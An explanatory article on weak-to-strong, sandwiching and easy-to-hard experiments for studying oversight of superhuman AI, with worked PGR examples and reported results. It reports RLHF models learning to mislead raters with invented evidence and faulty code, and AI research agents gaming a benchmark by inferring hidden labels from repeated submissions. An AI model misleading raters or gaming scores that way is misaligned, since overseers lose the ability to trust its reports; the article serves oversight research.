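# Weak-to-strong, sandwiching and easy-to-hard experiments as stand-ins for supervising superhuman AI

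## The supervision problem and why it is studied through stand-ins

Weak-to-strong, sandwiching and easy-to-hard experiments use today's AI models to study how people might supervise AI systems that outperform them. Researchers can't yet study this directly because no AI system outperforms people at everything. They instead use stand-ins, which are experiments with current models that imitate some features of the real situation and leave out others. A difference between a stand-in and the real situation that could make the stand-in's result misleading is called a disanalogy.

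### Training on human judgements

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It learns most of what it knows this way, but at this stage it continues text and does not readily follow instructions. To fix this, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples.

The best-known way to fine-tune on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. People rate a set of the model's outputs, often by comparing two answers and picking the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. They use a reward model because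 this last step needs far more judgements than people could supply. One variant, direct preference optimization, drops the reward model and trains the original model directly on the comparisons.

All of this assumes that people can recognize a good output, even if they could not write down a formula for it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) traces the method to that intuition. It also cites a review that found most major RLHF papers did not report how often their raters agreed, so the field has mostly assumed that the ratings are reliable.

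Wen and colleagues distinguish three easily confused scores. The true reward measures what the developers want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the verdict of an individual rater, who usually has limited time. The training reward is the reward model's score, the only one of the three that training raises directly. A better reward model brings the training reward closer to the human reward. The supervision problem is the gap between the human reward and the true reward, which a better reward model does not narrow.

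Human ratings are no longer the only source of feedback, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes several others. In mathematics and programming, software can compare a final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests, so no person needs to look at each output. For open-ended tasks, developers use learned reward models or ask another language model to judge, but those scores remain proxies for what people want. Automatic checks greatly reduce the work of human raters, but somebody still has to supply the known solution or write the tests, and many tasks that matter in practice can't be checked this way.

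### Where human judgement gives out

RLHF works well as long as raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run, so their ratings would carry little information about either.

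Wen and colleagues measured a small version of this problem by applying RLHF to two models of about seven billion parameters, one for answering questions about long passages and one for programming. They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers to the reading questions that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. With the first reward model, the raters' overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than choosing between the two answers at random. The trained question-answering model had become good at selecting or inventing evidence for wrong answers,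 and the programming model at writing faulty code that passed the simple tests raters tend to write.

The time limits affect how far this result generalizes, because much of the raters' weakness came from hurry. A rater with an afternoon to spend would have caught more errors. Extra time does not solve the problem when the rater lacks the necessary knowledge, which is the case that matters for superhuman systems. Still, the experiment used ordinary training methods, with no deliberate attempt to produce a misleading model, so it is decent evidence that the problem can arise under ordinary conditions.

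The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that raters may also mark down correct answers they cannot follow, and that training would then discourage outputs beyond the raters' understanding. Some of the noise in human feedback is unrelated to difficulty. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.

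The wider worry is that a model's abilities may grow, and transfer to new situations, faster than the supervision meant to direct them. The model would then be highly competent in situations where people have never checked its behaviour and perhaps could not. The argument known as the sharp left turn is a stark version of this worry.

### Three roles in every stand-in

Testing a remedy for this is awkward. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, note that with current systems the proposed techniques are often both unnecessary and cumbersome. If the overseers can already check a model's work, a technique to help them has little to do. If nobody can check the work, nobody can tell whether the technique succeeded. (Scalable oversight is a name for methods that strengthen the supervisor, such as critiques, debate or splitting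 a task into parts. Some authors use it for the whole problem as well.)

Stand-ins get around this by using an answer key, a set of correct answers that the researchers hide from the supervisor. The supervisor does not have all the answers, but provides labels, feedback or judgements to train or oversee the student, a more capable model. The researchers then grade the result against the answer key.

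Three setups fill these roles differently. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the weak-to-strong setup, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, puts a model between non-experts who oversee it and experts who grade the outcome. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) points out that hard training data is by definition difficult to label correctly, so the easy-to-hard setup trains a model on easy problems, where labels are reliable, and tests it on hard ones.

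| Setup | Supervisor | Student | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong | A weaker model, whose predictions serve as labels | A stronger pretrained model, fine-tuned on those labels | The dataset's correct labels |
| Sandwiching | People without the relevant expertise (in artificial sandwiching, a weaker model) | A model more able than those people and less able than experts | Experts' verdicts at the end, or the existing labels of a test |
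| Easy-to-hard | Whoever labelled the easy problems, correctly | A model trained on the easy problems only | Correct answers to the hard problems |

The supervisor is weak in a different way in each row. A weak-to-strong student learns from labels that are partly wrong, while an easy-to-hard student learns from correct labels that cover only problems easier than the ones that matter. In sandwiching, the non-experts may improve their judgements along the way by questioning the model and using other tools, as long as no expert helps them.

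Researchers often also train a copy of the student on the answer key and treat that copy's performance as the ceiling, the best result they assume supervision can reach. They then measure success by how close the student comes to the ceiling under weaker supervision.

Researchers still use these setups, with changes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, keeps the weak supervisor but withholds its labels from the student where they are likely to do harm.

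### The running example: does this proof contain an error?

We can compare the setups on one task, in which a judge reads a mathematical problem and a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, then decides whether the proof contains an error. An error is a step that does not follow, or a gap that a competent reader could not fill in routinely. The student is a model that judges proofs in this way. The supervisor is a small model or a person with modest mathematical training, and the answer key consists of specialists' verdicts. In the easy-to-hard version, the supervisor gives correct verdicts on school-level proofs, and the researchers test the student on advanced ones.

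The task suits the purpose because a proof can look right and be wrong, and checking the final answer does not settle the matter. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, found that the score of OpenAI's o3 model dropped by almost 30% when graders required a valid proof and not only a correct final answer. (Software can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. The example leaves those out.)

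Their corpus also indicates how accurate an answer key can be. Thirteen judges, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it, graded 5,062 proofs by AI models. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed in 90.4% of cases. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*², which gives *p* of about 5%. The true rate may well be higher, because assuming independence favors the judges. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and when both overlook the same error they agree. GPT-5 already matched the human judges on this task, with 90.8% accuracy. The experts are then no longer clearly better than the student, and some of the student's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the key.

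Research-level proofs are harder to grade. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians set AI systems problems whose solutions they have not yet published. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company initially believed its attempt at one problem was likely correct, but concluded that it was wrong after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by the community. Scientific American described most of that round's submissions as "very convincing nonsense". *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) assembled a set of refereed proofs from the next round to test automatic checkers. Expert answer keys at this level are small and expensive. This one has 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, and two or three mathematicians refereed each submission.

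The systems have improved since. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), in the third round, held in October 2026, the best system passed nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra passed seven, under a standard that tolerates minor, easily corrected errors. A higher share of correct proofs does not make the remaining errors easier to find, and the organisers now include the burden of reading a wrong proof in the evaluation.

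All these figures are real. The numbers that go with the running example in later sections are invented for illustration.

### Six questions to put to any stand-in

Burns and colleagues list several disanalogies and assumptions of their setup. Together with points from the other literature, these yield six questions that apply to any stand-in. Researchers can investigate questions 1 to 3 by varying an experiment. Questions 4 to 6 are harder because they concern features that the usual designs leave out.

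1. Does the supervisor err as people would, in ways the student could copy? Models learn from human writing and may become very good at predicting what a human grader will think, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency. A small model's mistakes about proofs may be of a different kind, which a larger model has no ready way to reproduce. The student would then look better than it would under human supervision.

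2. Did the student gain its knowledge other than from human answers? Pretraining text is likely to include many worked proofs and discussions of where proofs go wrong. The supervisor's job is then elicitation, getting the model to use what it already has, and it may be artificially easy because the model has seen people do the very same thing. This is pretraining leakage. Abilities beyond the human level would have no such written record.

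3. Might the student work against its supervision, or might training push the signal until it fails? Burns and colleagues assume that pretrained models do not come with long-term goals that would lead them to deceive their trainers. Failure under heavy training needs no such goals. When Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models to win a judge's approval, the approval rate climbed and accuracy stayed flat.

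4. Can anyone grade the result? In a stand-in somebody can, by design. For tasks that only a superhuman model can solve there will be no answer key, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. A proof-checking model that beats every specialist would leave the researchers with disagreements they could not adjudicate.

5. Do people supervise conduct, or only answers? A verdict on a proof is a single answer. An AI agent that works for days on a software project takes a long series of actions, and the finished product may reveal little about them. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) argues that evaluations of final outputs cannot distinguish correct reasoning from reasoning that merely produces correct-looking results, and that comparing pairs of answers misses inconsistencies over long sequences. Bowman and colleagues count the multiple-choice format among the limits of their own sandwiching experiment.

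6. Does ability keep growing after supervision ends? In the usual stand-in the researchers train the student, test it and stop. Yang and colleagues survey methods under which a model increasingly generates its own tasks and obtains its own rewards, up to an idealised loop that needs little continued human input. A proof-checker in such a loop could go on learning from proofs that no person had read, and a good score on the day supervision ended would say little about its verdicts a year later.

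## Running a weak-to-strong experiment

A weak-to-strong experiment needs two pretrained models of different sizes, a dataset with an answer key and a few fine-tuning runs. Burns and colleagues described the procedure in December 2023. Later work often keeps the name but changes who sees the answer key, so the original is worth knowing in some detail.

### The procedure

Researchers first divide the data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, uses four parts: one to train the supervisor, one for the supervisor to label, one to decide when to stop training the student, and one for the final test. Similar items must stay in the same part. If two attempts at the same theorem landed in different parts, the supervisor could end up labelling a proof very like one whose correct verdict it had already seen, and its labels would be more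 accurate than they should be. In the running example, the experiment then goes as follows.

1. Fine-tune the small model on the first part of the data, using the answer key. This model is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor judge the proofs in the second part, which are new to it. Its verdicts are the weak labels. On yes-or-no tasks like this one, Burns and colleagues keep them as probabilities (say, a 70% chance that the proof contains an error) and do not round them.
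3. Fine-tune the large model on the weak labels. This is the student, and it never sees the answer key.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on the answer key, preferably for the same proofs, so that only the labels differ. Its score is the ceiling.
5. Score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on the test proofs, and compute the performance gap recovered (PGR).

The supervisor in step 1 learns from correct answers but remains weak because it is a small model. It stands for a person who has had every chance to learn the task and still can't follow the harder proofs.

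Training the student for too long can make it copy its supervisor's errors. A student that learned to reproduce the weak labels perfectly would be exactly as good as its supervisor. Burns and colleagues saw the start of this when the supervisor was much smaller than the student. Accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the student had gone through the training data once. The natural remedy is to stop early, but the researchers must choose the stopping point without the correct labels, as real supervisors would have to. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues stopped according to the student's agreement with weak labels on held-out data. Stopping according to the correct labels, which they call cheating, would have added about 10 percentage points of PGR.

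Researchers can also let the answer key influence the experiment through their choice of training method. If they try twenty methods and keep the one with the best PGR, they have used the key to choose. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked results against the key many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks out of that process until the end.

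For a first test of an idea, researchers can freeze both models and train only a linear classifier on each one's internal activations. Burns and colleagues found that this took much less time than fine-tuning and showed similar trends, though accuracy was lower.

### Computing PGR, and when not to trust it

The measure compares the student's gain over its supervisor with the largest gain that the experiment assumes possible:

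PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor judges 60% of the test proofs correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. PGR can fall below 0 if the student does worse than its supervisor, and it can exceed 1 because the ceiling is just the score of another trained model, which the student can beat. PGR doesn't measure absolute quality, and the student in this example still gets one proof in four wrong.

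The trouble with a ratio is its denominator. If the supervisor scored 86%, the student 88% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR would again be 0.5, but the whole gap would be four points. One point of luck in the student's score would then move PGR by 0.25, compared with 0.03 in the first case. With the gap written as *g* and PGR as *P*, and treating the sampling errors of the three scores as independent, the standard error of PGR is roughly

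(1/*g*) · √(σ²(student) + (1 − *P*)² σ²(supervisor) + *P*² σ²(ceiling))

On a test of 1,000 proofs, this gives about 0.05 for the 30-point gap and 0.31 for the four-point gap. The second experiment would be compatible with anything from no generalization to complete recovery. (The three models take the same test, so their errors are not really independent, and the true figure may be somewhat smaller. On the other hand, the formula ignores the variation between training runs, which can be considerable.)

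EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999 out of 1 on them, which left almost no gap to divide by. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing two models that differ widely on the task. Publishing the three underlying scores next to PGR also helps, since readers can't reconstruct them from the ratio.

Errors in the answer key do little damage if they are independent of the models' mistakes. Suppose 5% of the specialists' verdicts on a yes-or-no task have such errors. A model whose true accuracy is *a* will then score 0.05 + 0.9*a*. The scores of 60%, 75% and 90% become 59%, 72.5% and 86%, and PGR is still 0.5, though the smaller gap makes it slightly noisier. Systematic errors are worse, because if the specialists always miss the same kind of gap in a proof, the ceiling model will learn to miss it too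 and be marked correct when it does.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues used a series of pretrained models that shared GPT-4's architecture and pretraining data and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Their "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model in this series, not GPT-2 itself. They tested three kinds of task.

The first was a set of 22 language datasets, covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar topics, all converted to yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovered about half the gap. PGR rose with the size of the supervisor and, more encouragingly, with the size of the student.

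The results went the other way in chess, where the models had to find the best first move in puzzles from the website Lichess. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labeled another 50,000 for the student, and 5,000 more were used for testing. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Some large students with very weak supervisors even did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR doesn't reflect this because its formula doesn't include the student's performance before fine-tuning, so anyone running the experiment should measure that too.

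In the third task, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies a human rater had preferred, using OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT's reward models. This task is the closest of the three to how developers supervise their models, and it gave the poorest results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. An extra round of ordinary next-word training on the replies, with the preferences removed, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Combining this with stopping by the answer key brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, but in practice there is no answer key. The labels treated as correct here are human preferences, so a PGR of 1 would only have meant matching a model trained on the raters' choices.

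The results showed that a student can outperform the labels it learns from, by a wide margin on some tasks. The margin grew with the student's ability on language tasks but shrank in chess, so the results don't establish that it generally grows with ability, which matters for supervising superhuman systems. Burns and colleagues left open why the language tasks and reward modelling differed. They also ran smaller tests with other kinds of supervisor error, with image models and with training only on easy examples, and had some success on chess using a chain of intermediate models.

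### The confidence loss

The best-known improvement from that work changes what the student learns from. In ordinary fine-tuning, the training penalty, or loss, is the cross-entropy (CE) between the student's prediction and the weak label, which grows as the student puts less probability on what the label favours. Burns and colleagues added a second term that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction:

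*L* = (1 − *α*) · CE(*f*(*x*), *w*(*x*)) + *α* · CE(*f*(*x*), *h*(*x*))

Here *f*(*x*) is the student's probability that proof *x* contains an error, and *w*(*x*) is the supervisor's. The term *h*(*x*) is the student's prediction converted to 1 if *f*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *t* and to 0 otherwise. The weight *α* starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

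The formula amounts to training the student on a weighted average of the supervisor's label *w*(*x*) and the student's own thresholded prediction *h*(*x*), which is (1 − *α*)*w*(*x*) + *αh*(*x*). Suppose the supervisor gives a proof a 60% chance of containing an error and the student gives it 30%. Ordinary training would pull the student's estimate up towards 60%. If the threshold is about one half, then *h*(*x*) = 0. With *α* = 0.5 the target is then 30%, so the student's estimate doesn't change. With *α* = 0.75 the target is 15%, so the student's estimate moves further from the supervisor's.

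With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. (The paper's figure of about half for GPT-2-level supervision is a looser summary, so 25% is the right comparison for the 80%.) In the running example, this would raise the student from 67.5% to 84%. Burns and colleagues also checked that the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, which was the method's purpose.

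The second term strengthens the student's existing predictions, so the method helps only when the student is right more often than the supervisor where they disagree. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, and it hurt performance on some datasets. The method also requires a rough estimate of how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as positive, which suits datasets balanced between yes and no. If only one proof in five contained an error, that setting would push the student to label many sound proofs as flawed, and the researchers would have to estimate the proportion from the weak labels. The method also has no obvious equivalent for tasks where the model writes an answer.

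Most of the other ideas they tried did not help, including stronger regularization, updating only a small part of the model's weights, losses designed for noisy labels, and averaging weights over training. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. They didn't tune these methods carefully, so the failures are weak evidence against them.

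### Replication on open models

EleutherAI's experiment used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on the language datasets from Burns and colleagues, plus a few others. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that had a gap to measure. Different developers trained the two models, so the effect doesn't depend on a shared architecture or shared pretraining data, and the basic finding on language tasks looks solid.

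The confidence loss did less well. It beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but neither of EleutherAI's statistical tests reached the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.135 and 0.079). This is largely consistent with what Burns and colleagues found. By EleutherAI's estimate, its two models sit in the range of sizes where Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit, and their large gains came with much bigger gaps between the weak and strong models. EleutherAI also tried retraining a fresh student on the first student's labels, two other loss functions, and several ways of filtering or correcting labels with classifiers on the student's activations, but none gave a consistent improvement.

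EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, any remaining gap to the ceiling would reflect what the ceiling model learned from the ground-truth labels rather than knowledge the student failed to use. PGR can't distinguish the two, so a value of 0.6 may mean poor elicitation or a ceiling set too high.

### Teaching by contrast: on-policy distillation

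Much of the 2026 work described as weak-to-strong has moved from labels to distillation, in which a student learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher provides its probabilities at each word. A student judging a proof would receive guidance on every word of its reasoning as well as its final verdict.

Training a student to match a weaker teacher predictably makes the student worse, because it pulls the student toward the teacher's level. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter student to match a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Before training, the student scored 56.7% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, and the teacher scored 51.3%. After training,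 the student scored about 50%.

Their remedy is to transfer only what the teacher learned. The teacher had become better at mathematics through reinforcement learning with an automatic check of its final answers, and the researchers had copies of it from before and after. For each possible next word *v*, they reward the student by

*r*(*v*) = log *π*(after)(*v*) − log *π*(before)(*v*)

where *π* is the teacher's probability for that word. The reward is positive for words that the teacher's training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. The teacher's remaining habits, including its limitations, cancel out. A second term keeps the student close to its starting point.

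A hypothetical example shows how the student can end up ahead of the teacher. Suppose the reasoning can continue in a good way or a bad way, and training raised the teacher's chance of the good continuation from 20% to 50%, which multiplied its odds by four. With the second term at its standard weight, a student that already chose the good continuation half the time would also have its odds multiplied by four, so it would reach 80%, whereas matching the teacher would have left it at 50%.

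Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, apply the same subtraction to more kinds of model pairs. They subtract a worse small model's output from a better one's, add the difference to the output of the student's original version, and train the student to match the sum. The two small models can be one model before and after reinforcement learning, or two pretrained models of different sizes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, on AIME 2024 for Feng and colleagues and averaged over four mathematics competitions for Yu and colleagues.

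| Student | Source of the contrast | Better small model | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B (Feng and colleagues) | 1.5B model before and after reinforcement learning | 51.3 | 56.7 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B (Feng and colleagues) | The same | 51.3 | 72.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Feng and colleagues) | The same | 51.3 | 48.3 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (Yu and colleagues) | 4B model before and after reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 17.0 | 51.8 |
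| Qwen3-8B (Yu and colleagues) | Pretrained models of 4B and 0.6B | 14.9 | 17.0 | 23.0 |

The supervisor was much weaker in some rows than in others. The largest gain, from 17.0 to 51.8, came with a teacher half the student's size that scored 48.8, almost three times the student's starting score. This is still weak-to-strong in the original sense if the student would have scored well above 48.8 when trained on the answer key, but showing that requires measuring this ceiling. The last row is the clearest case, because both small models scored below the student and nobody trained them for the purpose, yet the student still gained six points.

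The answer key enters these experiments in different places. In Feng and colleagues' method it shapes the teacher, through the automatic check, and reaches the student only by way of the teacher. Burns and colleagues' supervisor learned from the key in the same way, so the analogy holds up. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, do something different. Their student practises on problems with an automatic check of its own answers, and the weak teacher only adjusts the updates. Where *g* is the update that the check calls for and *d* is the direction in which the teacher's training moved it, the student follows

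*g* + *λ*(*d* · *g*)*d*

with *λ* zero or positive. The component of the update along the teacher's direction gets larger and the rest stays the same. If *g* is zero then so is the whole expression, so the teacher adds no destination of its own. It mainly affects the speed. Park and colleagues report that students reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than with the check alone. That is a useful saving for developers, but a student that consults the answer key at every step can't show how people would supervise a model whose work they are unable to check.

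Other work evaluates models without an answer key. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses models of three billion parameters to teach models of seven and eight billion to answer chat requests, again by contrasting the small model before and after training. It reports an average gain of about 16.5% over the untrained models in win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, on two benchmarks. The judge on both benchmarks is another language model, so the result depends on how reliable that judge is. Measuring PGR on a dataset with correct labels avoids this problem.

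### Cheap experiments and automated search

The original setup is attractive mainly because it is easy to run. It works with any pair of models and any task that has an answer key, and it needs no human participants, so researchers can test a new idea within hours. Burns and colleagues add that a method that worked would be useful immediately, since it would let developers train today's models with less expert labelling.

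In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues made about the fullest use of this speed so far. Working with the AI company Anthropic, they had AI agents do the research. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. They chose this pair because the gap between the models was large, the supervisor was better than chance, and each fine-tuning run took under two hours. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 hours that cost about $18,000, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

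One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as evidence that may be wrong. It estimates how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example and uses Bayes' rule to combine this with the student's initial estimate. Suppose the supervisor flags 70% of flawed proofs and 40% of sound ones, and the student gives a particular proof a 20% chance of being flawed. If the supervisor flags it, the corrected probability is (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 30%. The student trains on these corrected labels, its new estimates replace the old ones, and the process repeats. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, relies on consistency. Its final stage ignores the labels and favours versions of the student whose preference between two replies stays the same when their order changes. In such cases, a high PGR comes much more from the student's own structure than from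 the supervisor.

The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they ended up tuning on the test data. They also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and inferred the correct label from the change in PGR. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and on programming tasks agents ran the code to see whether it worked. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

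Tasks that the agents hadn't optimised for provide better evidence. The researchers applied the two best methods to judging mathematical answers and computer code, changing only the methods' settings. The first reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human-tuned methods had reached about half that. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, because it relied on the student's initial opinions, which weren't good enough. So some of the gains were real, but some depended on the data on which the agents had found them. The results also count against EleutherAI's suggestion that little remains to elicit, at least on datasets other than EleutherAI's own.

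The researchers also tried one method on a production model, training Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the helpfulness of chat replies. Accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute this to a weak starting signal: the untrained model's preferences between two replies were too weak to correct any labels. They suspect that a better way of asking would have helped, such as letting the model reason before answering. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting method that had reached 0.78, so it is still unknown how the 0.97 method would do on a production model.

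## Running a sandwiching experiment

Sandwiching experiments use human supervisors, whereas weak-to-strong experiments replace them with a small model. This makes sandwiching the closest of the three setups to the work of a human overseer, but also slower than weak-to-strong. A single judgement can take a participant ten minutes or more, and researchers often need several attempts before a method works.

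### The proposal and the protocol

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, observed that GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, had absorbed so much medical writing that it could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on an internet forum. By default, though, it continued a prompt much as one of those strangers might. Cotra wanted researchers to practise drawing out such knowledge with overseers who lack it. She suggested finding ways for people who are worse than the model at a task to reproduce the judgements of people who are better at it. For instance, people who can't program might oversee a model that writes code, with software engineers as the experts. She favoured tasks that can't be scored adequately by an automatic method, because such a method would leave the overseers with little to do.

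Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol. In the running example, it goes as follows.

1. Check that the task fits. The researchers test everyone separately on a sample of proofs. Suppose the non-experts judge 55% of them correctly, the model 70% and individual specialists 92%, measured against verdicts that a panel of specialists agreed on.
2. Give the non-experts the model and a method for overseeing it. They may question the model, write instructions for it or train it. They may not consult specialists or read anything that specialists have written on the subject.
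3. Let the non-experts revise their approach until they are convinced that the model judges proofs reliably.
4. Have the specialists grade the result, and compare it with what the same model achieves when specialists supervise it themselves.
5. Revise the method in light of the grades and return to step 2 with new proofs.

Steps 2 and 3 are the inner loop, in which the non-experts try to align the model. The outer loop repeats the inner one and adds steps 4 and 5, in which the researchers improve the method. The inner loop imitates the real problem, so nobody in it should see the answer key. The outer loop lets researchers discover mistakes before they do any harm, which overseers of a superhuman system would not be able to do. Bowman and colleagues therefore want to end up with methods that succeed in the inner loop at the first attempt. Researchers who have revised a method ten times on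 proofs need to try it on a different task before they can claim it does so. The same applies to a weak-to-strong method they have picked by its PGR.

In step 3 the non-experts decide when to stop, so their confidence matters as well as their accuracy. If they are right 78% of the time but believe they are right 99% of the time, they will act on their mistakes, whereas knowing their true accuracy would let them treat their verdicts with caution.

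Bowman and colleagues relaxed the protocol in two ways in their experiment. First, they kept the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but not train it. They argue that this is a minor limitation because a successful team's answers could later serve as training data. Second, they used a test's existing labels instead of experts. This saves a lot of money, but it limits the experiment to questions with a known answer and removes step 4's comparison with an expert-supervised model.

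### What Bowman and colleagues found

The experiment used two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading one usually takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five.

The data-labelling company Surge AI hired ten people, five for each test. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, trained with RLHF. Participants could ask it anything and restart the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

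| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, votes pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

A person working with the model scored about ten points higher on both tests than the strongest version of the model alone. With 100 questions, the sampling error on such a score is around four points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. The figures exclude one participant from each group, who scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help. Excluding them was reasonable because someone who beats the model unaided isn't a non-expert in the sense the design requires, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that doing so also made it harder to observe cases where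 the model doesn't help. The expert score for MMLU is the test makers' estimate of what a committee of specialists would achieve, so nobody measured how far above the model experts would score.

As participants' accuracy rose, their average confidence rose too, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. These averages are close to the actual scores, but the most confident answers were wrong much more often than their confidence implied. The pooled vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong. On QuALITY it reached that level on 89 questions, and 12% of those answers were wrong. Part of this overconfidence comes from the pooling, which multiplies participants' probabilities together as if their views were independent, although they had all consulted the same model. But individual participants also became less well calibrated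 on MMLU when they had the model (their calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points), and some accepted confident, plausible claims that were false.

Bowman and colleagues also departed from the protocol by showing participants the correct answer after each question so that they could find out which strategies worked. Participants seem to have learned little from this, since accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But it meant they didn't have to decide without feedback whether their method was good enough to trust.

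### Why the comparison with the model alone matters

Suppose the non-experts in the running example judge 78% of the proofs correctly with the model's help, up from 55% alone. That 23-point gain overstates the success of their oversight, because the model scores 70% by itself and they could have gained 15 of the points by copying its verdict every time. Measured from the model's score, they gained eight points, or 36% of the gap between the model and the specialists.

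A slightly cleverer strategy gains more without any ability to evaluate the model. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among *c* options on the rest. Alone, they will score

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*c*

If they answer the questions they know and copy the model on the others, and the model is right with probability *m*, they will score

*k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

On a yes-or-no task, a score of 55% implies that *k* is 10%, and the strategy then yields 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 73%. Only the last five points would require some skill at telling when the model is wrong, and even those might not, because the formula assumes that whether people know an answer is unrelated to whether the model gets it right. If the model were wrong on every proof that people could judge for themselves, the strategy would reach 80%. Researchers can check this assumption by recording each person's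 verdict on a proof before showing them the model's.

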